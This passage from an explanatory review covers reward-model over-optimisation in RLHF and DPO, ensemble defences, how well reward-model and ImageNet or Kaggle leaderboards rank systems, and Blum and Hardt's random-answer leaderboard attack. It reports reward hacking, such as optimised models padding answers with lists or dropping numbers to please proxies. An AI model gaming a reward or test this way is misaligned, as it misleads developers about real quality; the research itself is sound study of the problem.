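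Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the larger of two language models did not exploit the proxy faster. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment compared only these two sizes.

A KL divergence of 10 nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation pressure for every method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more to reach the decline. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and every such change adds to the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

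In these experiments, the usual KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but at any given distance it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

Collecting new comparisons along the way looks more promising on paper. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one. If every round follows the same formula from its own starting point, each adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

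d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra β × d × log k is the benefit of retraining. With the illustrative values above (β = 0.4 and d = 4.5), four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gold score of 1.79. This gain is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail once the rounds become too short.

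### What an artificial judge leaves out

A real reward model may fail to predict the judgements in its training data, and those judgements may fail to reflect what people want, for example when an answer only looks correct. The gold model's judgements are correct by definition, so the experiment covers only the first kind of failure, and real over-optimisation could begin sooner. The gold model may also have been too easy for the proxies to imitate, because they all belonged to the same model family and could share errors that would count as correct.

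Gao and colleagues also did not expect their language models to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may break down for systems that can. All the detailed results come from one collection of prompts, although the curves looked similar in a second setting, where models answered questions using web search.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

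After 2022 many developers moved to methods that don't use a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. These methods might be expected to avoid over-optimisation because they have no reward model to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation even in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods (IPO and SLiC) at seven strengths of KL penalty. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then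 fell for all three methods, though IPO was the least affected. When the penalty was weak, most models peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model did worst, moving far from its starting point and deteriorating almost at once.

That last result need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the language model hardly mattered, because in DPO the language model also serves as the reward model. A small language model in DPO therefore resembles a small proxy reward model, and small proxies also did badly in the earlier experiment.

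Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which very different models can satisfy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one person who preferred the first to the second and another who preferred the second to the first. DPO then pushes the model only to make those two answers equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time satisfies this, and so does a model that nearly always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many models that favour unjudged answers can satisfy the objective.

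The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't establish which equation describes it. The win rates also came from GPT-4's judgments rather than human readers', and GPT-4 has its own biases.

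The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation persists across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection between finished answers. It cites work that says quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods. That can't be true for every kind of error, since expected quality never falls when the reward model's errors follow a bell curve.

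### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Their theorem assumes that gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each answer in a large pool is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The average gain is then at most

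σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Both limits come from picking the best of several random draws. For large n, the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and a budget of K nats allows about as much selection as choosing among e^K draws. The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which a share p is relevant. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than picking the best of roughly 2pM relevant answers. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves growth of the same form, even if the judgements are noisy.

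Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. A smaller language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had submitted to the Arena website, and the judge compared the answers in pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any n.

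For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80% for growth in proportion to √M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √log M, though the test did favour √log M for the two larger proxies. When the judge's choices were randomised, so that about a third of the labels changed, the fits fell to around 95–96%, and log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The data therefore show clearly that returns diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence that the square root belongs in the formula.

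If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise them by 15%, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise them by another 12%. The fitted curves also contain the constant a, so the percentages for the measured gains will be different. With or without the constant, the second tenfold increase adds about 88% as much gold score as the first and requires ten times as many additional comparisons.

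Some of the agreement between theory and experiment is looser than it looks. At n = 8,192 the KL divergence is only about 8 nats, while log M for 300,000 comparisons is 12.6. The fit assumes that the data is the tighter limit at that size, which would require p to be below roughly 0.5%. That is plausible with a thousand mostly unrelated prompts, but the paper treats p as a stylised quantity and doesn't estimate it. The gold scores were also not normally distributed in the four prompts examined, so the formula may hold under weaker assumptions than its proof uses. The paper leaves training a language model against the proxies, and using human judges, to future work.

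Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), since a larger one risks over-optimisation. Their theorem doesn't establish that risk, because an upper limit on the gain is compatible both with a gold score that levels off at the limit and with one that collapses after reaching it. In the construction they use to show that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons, so the two are equal on average and a larger budget never lowers the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to rate some answers higher than the data justify. The fitted curves can't show whether it falls, because they describe only the height of each peak and not what happens after it.

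### Asking several reward models

If one reward model overrates a bad answer by accident, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance. The last two are pessimistic because they give an answer a lower score than the plain average would when the reward models disagree.

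Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all five give another answer 0.7. The first answer has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.7. Taking the lowest score gives the first answer 0.4, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives it 0.62. The second answer gets 0.7 under both of these pessimistic rules, so both choose it.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They ran the main comparisons with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human judges. With best-of-n, neither pessimistic rule over-optimised up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean,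 and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy (the abstract gives 70%).

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Pessimistic ensembles alone only reduced it, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no visible loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty twenty times as large, which also gave up much of the improvement. These results show that pessimistic ensembles can push the decline beyond the range tested, but not that they eliminate it, because the best-of-n runs could not have shown a peak at 9 or 10 nats.

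Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained their base models five times from scratch, then trained five reward models from each, which gave 25 for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Under optimisation, however, two reward models from different base models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best on two of the three tasks.

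Ensembles of reward models built from different base models did better than ensembles built from a shared one, and both did better than single reward models. When the largest reward models chose summaries by best-of-n, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 90% of the time with different base models, 87.3% with a shared one and 85.3% with a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, quality still fell in some runs. Eisenstein and colleagues first measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. They found more decline when they used a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, so the first evaluator had probably shared some of the errors it was meant to catch.

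They also examined the optimised models' outputs. In the human comparisons for an assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. After optimisation against an ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left less to get wrong. All the reward models in an ensemble gave these habits high scores, so a pessimistic rule had no disagreement to penalise.

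The two teams agree that ensembles help, but Eisenstein and colleagues say their results are more negative. The difference in data probably explains much of this gap. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular style, whereas human judges slightly preferred longer summaries. Every reward model learned this preference, and optimisation exaggerated it. An ensemble protects against errors that its members make separately, but human preferences can lead them all to make the same error.

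The need to save memory and computation pushes developers towards the weaker kind of ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the extra memory and computation that several reward models need as a drawback, and seeks a way to estimate uncertainty from a single model with less of both. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save resources, such as giving one shared network several output layers or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. These savings usually rely on a common base model, and ensembles with a common base model gave less protection in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

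## Do the reward-model results apply to rankings of AI systems?

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted describe one language model at successive stages of optimisation, whereas a leaderboard compares many models from different developers at a single moment. Applying the curves to a leaderboard requires matching each part of the experiment to something on the leaderboard, and some parts match much better than others.

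### Matching the parts

The closest match is between the proxy reward and the benchmark score, since developers use both to choose between candidates. Gao and colleagues suggest that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the real aim includes doing well on new ones. A benchmark is also a finite set of samples. But a reward model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers, whereas a benchmark's answer key is usually correct for its own questions, and most of the benchmark's error comes from what those questions leave out.

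The gold score corresponds to the quality a benchmark is meant to measure. In the experiment, the researchers could check the gold score at every stage and see when it began to fall. Leaderboard readers have only other tests, which have faults of their own. A developer could therefore keep optimising a system after its quality has peaked and see only that its benchmark score is still rising.

The reward-model results apply less directly to a ranking of systems from competing developers. Along each experimental curve, only the amount of optimisation varies, while the starting model, reward model and training method stay the same. Competing developers may share only the benchmark. Each has its own starting model and its own curve, and the ranking compares one point from each curve. A fall in quality along one curve therefore doesn't by itself mean that any two systems are ranked in the wrong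 order.

KL divergence has no usable counterpart for rankings of AI systems. Calculating it requires the probabilities that a model gives its answers before and after optimisation. Leaderboard readers rarely have these, and competing systems don't share a starting model. Even with the probabilities, KL would be a poor way to compare optimisation between developers who use different methods, as Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In the examples below, d therefore stands for an optimisation pressure that nobody has measured.

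### From a curve to a rank reversal

Suppose two developers start with equally good models and optimise them for the same benchmark. Quality follows the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the score rises by one unit for each unit of d:

score = d

quality = d(1 − 0.2d)

One developer stops at d = 2, where its system has a score of 2 and a quality of 1.2. The other continues to d = 4, where its system has a score of 4 and a quality of 0.8. The benchmark therefore ranks the second system higher, although its quality is lower.

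A little algebra shows which other pairs would reverse. If the two systems are at distances a and b, with b the larger, then

quality at b − quality at a = (b − a)(1 − 0.2(a + b))

This is negative when a + b is more than 5, which is twice the distance at which quality peaks. A system that has passed the peak can therefore still be better than one that hasn't reached it. For example, quality is 1.23 at d = 2.8, slightly above the 1.20 at d = 2.

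These numbers are only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy scores well. A bend in the proxy curve would change the scores in the example, but the benchmark order would stay the same as long as the proxy kept rising.

The most direct evidence from Gao and colleagues' experiment is that reinforcement learning and best-of-n could have the same proxy score but different gold scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

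If two developers each used one of the two methods, their systems could tie on the leaderboard even though one was better, and which one was better would depend on how high the tied score was. If the worse system scored slightly higher, the leaderboard would rank the two in the wrong order. However, the two methods differed only modestly in quality at the same score, so this evidence casts more doubt on the order of close competitors than on the order of systems with widely separated scores.

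### When the ranked systems are reward models

Reward models have their own leaderboards. The most widely used, RewardBench (2024), ranks them by accuracy, meaning how often they score the better of two answers higher. Developers want to know how good a language model will become when trained or filtered with a particular reward model. Here researchers can measure something close to the intended quality, but only by carrying out the optimisation. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, describe full training runs as prohibitively expensive, which is why developers rely on benchmarks. Several teams have nevertheless done enough runs to check the rankings.

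Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in their training data. Each model was used in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. Kendall's tau between the ranking by RewardBench accuracy and the ranking by gold score was 0.66 after best-of-n and 0.47 after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues also used. If there were no ties, these values mean that accuracy put about 83% of pairs in the right order for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% expected by chance.

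Some of the disagreement suggests that the reward models' errors were more than simple noise. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions, and let s be the share of any proxy gain that is real. Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how accuracy then depends on s, but their integral simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

At 75% accuracy, half of any proxy gain is real, and at 90%, about 90% of it is. Under these assumptions, the more accurate reward model would always give the better result. In the experiment, however, reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently. With one gold model, quality hardly fell as n increased, while with another, almost every proxy led to a noticeable decline.

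*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results on those tests. That correlation is strong, but choosing the best of 16 answers applies fairly weak optimisation pressure, only about 1.8 nats. A correlation across 113 reward models of widely varying quality also reveals little about the order of the best few.

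The results with PPO were much less encouraging. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest scorers often failed to improve the language model because their developers had built them from a different model than the one being trained. Results were also much worse when a reward model had been trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run.

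The same paper suggests that developers may have been optimising for the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for the team's own, which it had tuned for other purposes. Malik and colleagues call this a possible sign of "metric capture". But the team's models also came from one controlled set of training recipes, which could explain some of the closer agreement.

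### Why the right order can be insufficient

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why accuracy matters less for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the top-scoring answer, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. If a reward model gives three likely answers scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it may rank them perfectly and still provide almost nothing to learn from.

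They call the spread of scores across a language model's own answers the reward variance. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't shorten it, because the comparison puts every reward model on the same scale.

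To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against five ordinary reward models and an artificial one. The artificial reward model ranked all answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together, so its accuracy was 100% and its variance was 0.11. The ordinary ones were between 59% and 66% accurate on the language model's own answers, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. True quality rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones.

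Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts had a rank correlation of −0.54 with accuracy on a standard set of answers and 0.71 with reward variance. Six models, one of them designed to make the point, are too few to show that accuracy does harm, and Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which models are compared. They also found that with longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the true reward and could fall, so the best choice of reward model depends on how long a developer plans to train.

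In their experiment with four public reward models, RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and which reward model gave the best result depended on the starting language model. No single leaderboard ranking could therefore have been right for every developer, even if nobody had tried to raise a benchmark score.

### Building a benchmark around over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark that would reveal how badly a reward model over-optimises. They define a degree of over-optimisation:

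γ = (area between the proxy and gold curves) / (area under the gold curve)

A value of 0 means the curves coincide. For the illustrative curves above, γ is 0.36 up to d = 2 and 1.14 up to d = 4.

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 reward models on school mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers to each problem. The gold score was whether the chosen answer was correct, so the results did not depend on an artificial judge. They then compared 16 benchmark designs. The design that RewardBench uses for mathematics contrasts human solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Scores under this design explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one language model and 1% for another. They attribute this partly to the human solutions being much shorter than the wrong answers, so a reward model could do well without judging the mathematics. A design with three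 correct and three wrong answers from a range of models explained 94% and 84% of the variation.

However, the designs that tracked γ most closely were not the best at predicting results with PPO. One design explained almost 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while the best design for PPO explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that they measured γ using best-of-n, so a benchmark that matches γ very closely may be specialised for best-of-n. With only 14 reward models, the difference between 74% and 83% could also be due to chance.

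Rankings can be less reliable outside mathematics. In a safety test with nine reward models, Kim and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between scores on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, and results after best-of-16. They warn that the AI judge made these results unstable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examines whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. For three benchmarks, it reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between benchmark scores and results after best-of-n or PPO, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

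Most of these studies optimised language models against reward models, without anyone deliberately trying to raise the benchmark scores. The results therefore show how well a ranking made under light optimisation pressure holds up when people use the ranked systems under heavy pressure. It holds up fairly well for best-of-n in several of the studies, and much less well for reinforcement learning. This is a reason for caution when choosing a system from a leaderboard for a use very different from what the benchmark tested, but it is only indirect evidence about developers who compete on the score itself.

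### Where ordinary benchmarks differ

Benchmark accuracy has a ceiling, whereas the scores in the reward-model experiments kept rising. A system whose uninflated score is 95% can gain at most five points from inflation, while one at 80% can gain twenty. The ceiling therefore limits inflation but leaves weaker systems more room to catch up. If both systems reach 100%, they tie, and the benchmark no longer ranks them.

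Many benchmark items also have checkable answers, so a longer explanation or a neater list won't earn a point for a wrong answer. This rules out much of what Eisenstein and colleagues saw when they optimised against reward models trained on human preferences. But checkable answers don't guarantee a useful ranking. Many RewardBench items have them, and accuracy on those items was a poor guide to results with PPO because those results depended on things the items did not measure.

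The most important difference is that training for a benchmark can improve the intended quality. Training a model on mathematics problems to raise its score will probably also make it better at mathematics. The curves are consistent with this, since quality rises with the score until the peak at α/(2β). If β were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the peak would be at d = 25 instead of 2.5, and every system on a leaderboard might still be on the rising side. The values measured for reward models give no reason to expect an early peak on a well-made set of mathematics problems.

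### Three predictions

The analogy still leads to predictions about order that we can test without knowing α, β or d exactly. Suppose system A starts 0.3 units better than system B, and each system's starting quality adds to both its score and its final quality. With the same curves as before, inflation is 0.2d².

| Pressure on A | Pressure on B | A's score | B's score | A's quality | B's quality | Order |
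|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.20 | right |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1.10 | 0.80 | right |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.20 | reversed |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 1.20 | reversed |

If all systems follow the same curve, equal pressure inflates their scores equally and preserves their order. This is true even at d = 4, where both systems are worse than at d = 2. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for two language models of different sizes, which fits this prediction. Their comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning shows how the ranking could fail, since developers who use different methods may get different quality for the same score.

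**Unequal pressure can change the ranking.** In the third row, neither system has reached its peak, but B overtakes A on the benchmark because B's developer applied somewhat more optimisation pressure.

**Optimisation pressure past the point where quality peaks can reverse the ranking, even when the system that started out better gets more of it.** Before the peak, extra pressure on A raises both its score and its quality, so it can't wrongly put A ahead. In the last row, extra pressure has made A worse than B, yet A's score is more than twice B's. If all systems start equally good and pass the peak by different amounts, the benchmark ranks them in reverse order of quality.

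*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small example of such a reversal, though among three versions of one language model rather than rival systems. The model was trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. At training steps 15, 30 and 45, the proxy reward was −0.350, −0.342 and −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions was 50%, 44% and 33%. Ranking the versions by reward therefore reverses their order by accuracy, giving a Kendall's tau of −1. With only 84 questions, each drop in accuracy is uncertain, but the overall decline was real. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points below its level before training. The KL divergence logged at step 45 was only about 0.007 nats, so a small KL divergence did not mean that accuracy had held steady.

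## Why have some heavily reused benchmarks kept models in the right order?

For most of the 2010s, developers of image-recognition models competed on the same few benchmarks and repeatedly tested their models on the same images. When researchers later tried those models on new images, the scores dropped sharply but the ranking hardly changed. This evidence predates large language models, and it is the best support for the view that rankings are more stable than scores.

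The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings largely carry over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures don't, even between similar datasets. He therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), starts from the standard criticisms that benchmarks invite gaming, that researchers may overfit to them, and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts these criticisms but points out that machine learning has advanced mainly by competing on benchmarks, which he explains by the fact that rankings carry over.

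Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, presents him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. It also quotes his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". He explains in the essay that researchers ignored the statisticians' advice to lock test sets away and instead put them online for everyone to reuse.

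### How much harm reuse could do

Luck affects any score on a limited number of items, and reusing the items can make the error larger. Suppose developers test k models on n items. If they fix all k models before seeing any scores, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that the error can reach √(k / n) if each model depends on earlier scores. For 10,000 items and 1,000 models, these formulas give errors of about 2.6 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants.

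*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows where the larger error comes from. A competitor who knows nothing about a yes-or-no test submits 1,000 lists of random answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. For each question, the competitor then submits the answer that most of the kept lists gave. On average, the kept lists are right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

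On 10,000 questions, the combined list would score about 57%, and the best single list about 51.6%. With 10,000 random lists, the combined list would score about 71%. These gains are smaller than the formula suggests when its constants are left out, but they are entirely inflation, because the combined list would still get only 50% on new questions. Few developers guess at random, but many combine the models that happened to score well, and Mania and colleagues note that this resembles combining the lists.

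### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how much years of reuse had inflated scores by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. For ImageNet, they returned to the original source, Flickr, and gathered photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers then followed the original instructions to pick the images that matched each label. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, and Recht and colleagues used it to test models from about a decade of research.

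| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Most models lost 11 to 14 points. On a more lenient measure, which accepts the right label anywhere among a model's five guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. The models' order still barely changed. The changes at the top of the table involve models that were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one, where each score has a margin of error of about one point.

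Across all the models, the two accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A 10-point lead on the old test therefore became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper, at 1.69. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old test images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, their lead should have shrunk on new images, but it grew.

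Recht and colleagues think the scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how often workers had matched the images to their labels. In the first, workers had selected each image 73% of the time on average, and accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. At 85% agreement it was 3.2 points below, and at 93% it was 2.1 points above. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. In each version, the relationship between old and new scores stayed close to a straight line.

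A simple model, which Recht and colleagues offer only as an illustration, shows how levels can move so much while order holds. Every image has a difficulty and every model has a single number for its skill. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, a model with skill 1.41 scores 84% and one with skill 0.71 scores 69%. Raising μ to 0.57 lowers these scores to 72% and 54%. Both levels drop and the gap widens, but no choice of μ and σ can put the less skilled model ahead. Rankings become fragile when one number no longer describes a model's skill, for example when one model is better at recognising animals and another at reading signs.

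Recht and colleagues could not have distinguished the effect of harder images from reuse that inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the new scores would have followed the same kind of line in either case. Equal inflation would not have changed the models' order.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner test because nobody has to recreate a test set. It normally splits each competition's hidden test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay secret until the end. If competitors overfit to the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones.

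Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were nearly equal, even though the most popular competition had received over 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, the scores differed by about one point in two competitions, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

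Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps. One did not split its test set at random, three had only 90 to 209 items in the public or private part, and the fifth drew all its items from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. They also found more large gaps than chance alone would produce, especially among top submissions, so a little overfitting probably occurred.

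This study is better evidence about score levels than about rank order. Roelofs and colleagues left out changes in rank because competitors with nearly equal scores swap places by luck even when nobody has overfitted. The leaders are often so close that one point of inflation could reorder them. When Blum and Hardt used a photo-quality competition's private data to compare the top ten entries on its public leaderboard, only two differed significantly from the leader.

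Deliberate tuning can also lower a competitor's final rank. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge in particle physics, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions, found that submissions sometimes overfit to public leaderboards, so it grades against the private ones. Such cases seem to be exceptions, since *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

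### A dataset made to be different

Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet as closely as possible, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot to match it only in size and number of classes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, people had carefully checked ImageNet's pictures, but Salaudeen and Hardt took theirs from a noisy web crawl and chose them only by how well their captions matched each class. When they trained well-known model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

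According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the comparison covered six designs that had each improved performance on ImageNet. That gives only 15 pairs, and landmark improvements are probably easier to rank than near ties. The experiment also compared ways of building a model, not finished models. It suggests that a researcher who picked the best design on ImageNet would have picked well for a different collection of images, if they could retrain it on those images.

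That order doesn't hold for every use. *LOVM* (2023) examined how to choose a vision model for a new task without testing it on that task. Its tasks covered ordinary photographs, unusual images and problems other than classification. The best order of models changed from task to task, so a single ranking by ImageNet accuracy couldn't be right for all of them.

### Why the worst case didn't happen

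One reason is that the models resembled each other. Mania and colleagues checked how often pairs of the 66 ImageNet models from Recht and colleagues' experiment were both right or both wrong about the same image. On average, pairs matched on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%.

Similar errors make a ranking more precise than the scores behind it. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between them. If two models are about equally accurate, the standard error of the gap is

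√(share of images on which they differ / number of images)

With 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 0.62 points if only one model is right on 38% of the images, and 0.39 points if only one is right on 15%. A test set that happens to contain many hard images lowers both scores, so most of the effect cancels out when the models are compared.

Similarity between models also limits the damage from reuse. The random-answer attack works because its lists make unrelated errors, so each score gives the competitor new information about the hidden answers. Scores for slightly different versions of one network give much less. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could support about 257,000 models chosen in advance, with a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity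 roughly quadrupled that number. When developers choose models in response to earlier scores, strong enough similarity can reduce the error from √(k/n) to about √(√k/n), or from 32 points to under 6 in the earlier example, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, this requires a high degree of similarity, and the 85% figure doesn't show that real models reached it.

Much of the similarity between models came from shared training data. Recht and colleagues point out that the usual workflow produced only models trained on the same fixed dataset with similar algorithms. Sharing a training set also kept the competition fair, because developers couldn't gain an advantage by finding training images closer to the test set.

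Developers may also have learned little from each score. If they use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they have few chances to fit the model to the test's quirks. Recht and colleagues had little evidence for choosing between this explanation and the limited range of models. Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations apply together.

### The Ladder

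Blum and Hardt turned the idea of ignoring small differences into an algorithm for running a leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and does the following for each submission:

1. Calculate its accuracy on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the best displayed score by more than the step size, display the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

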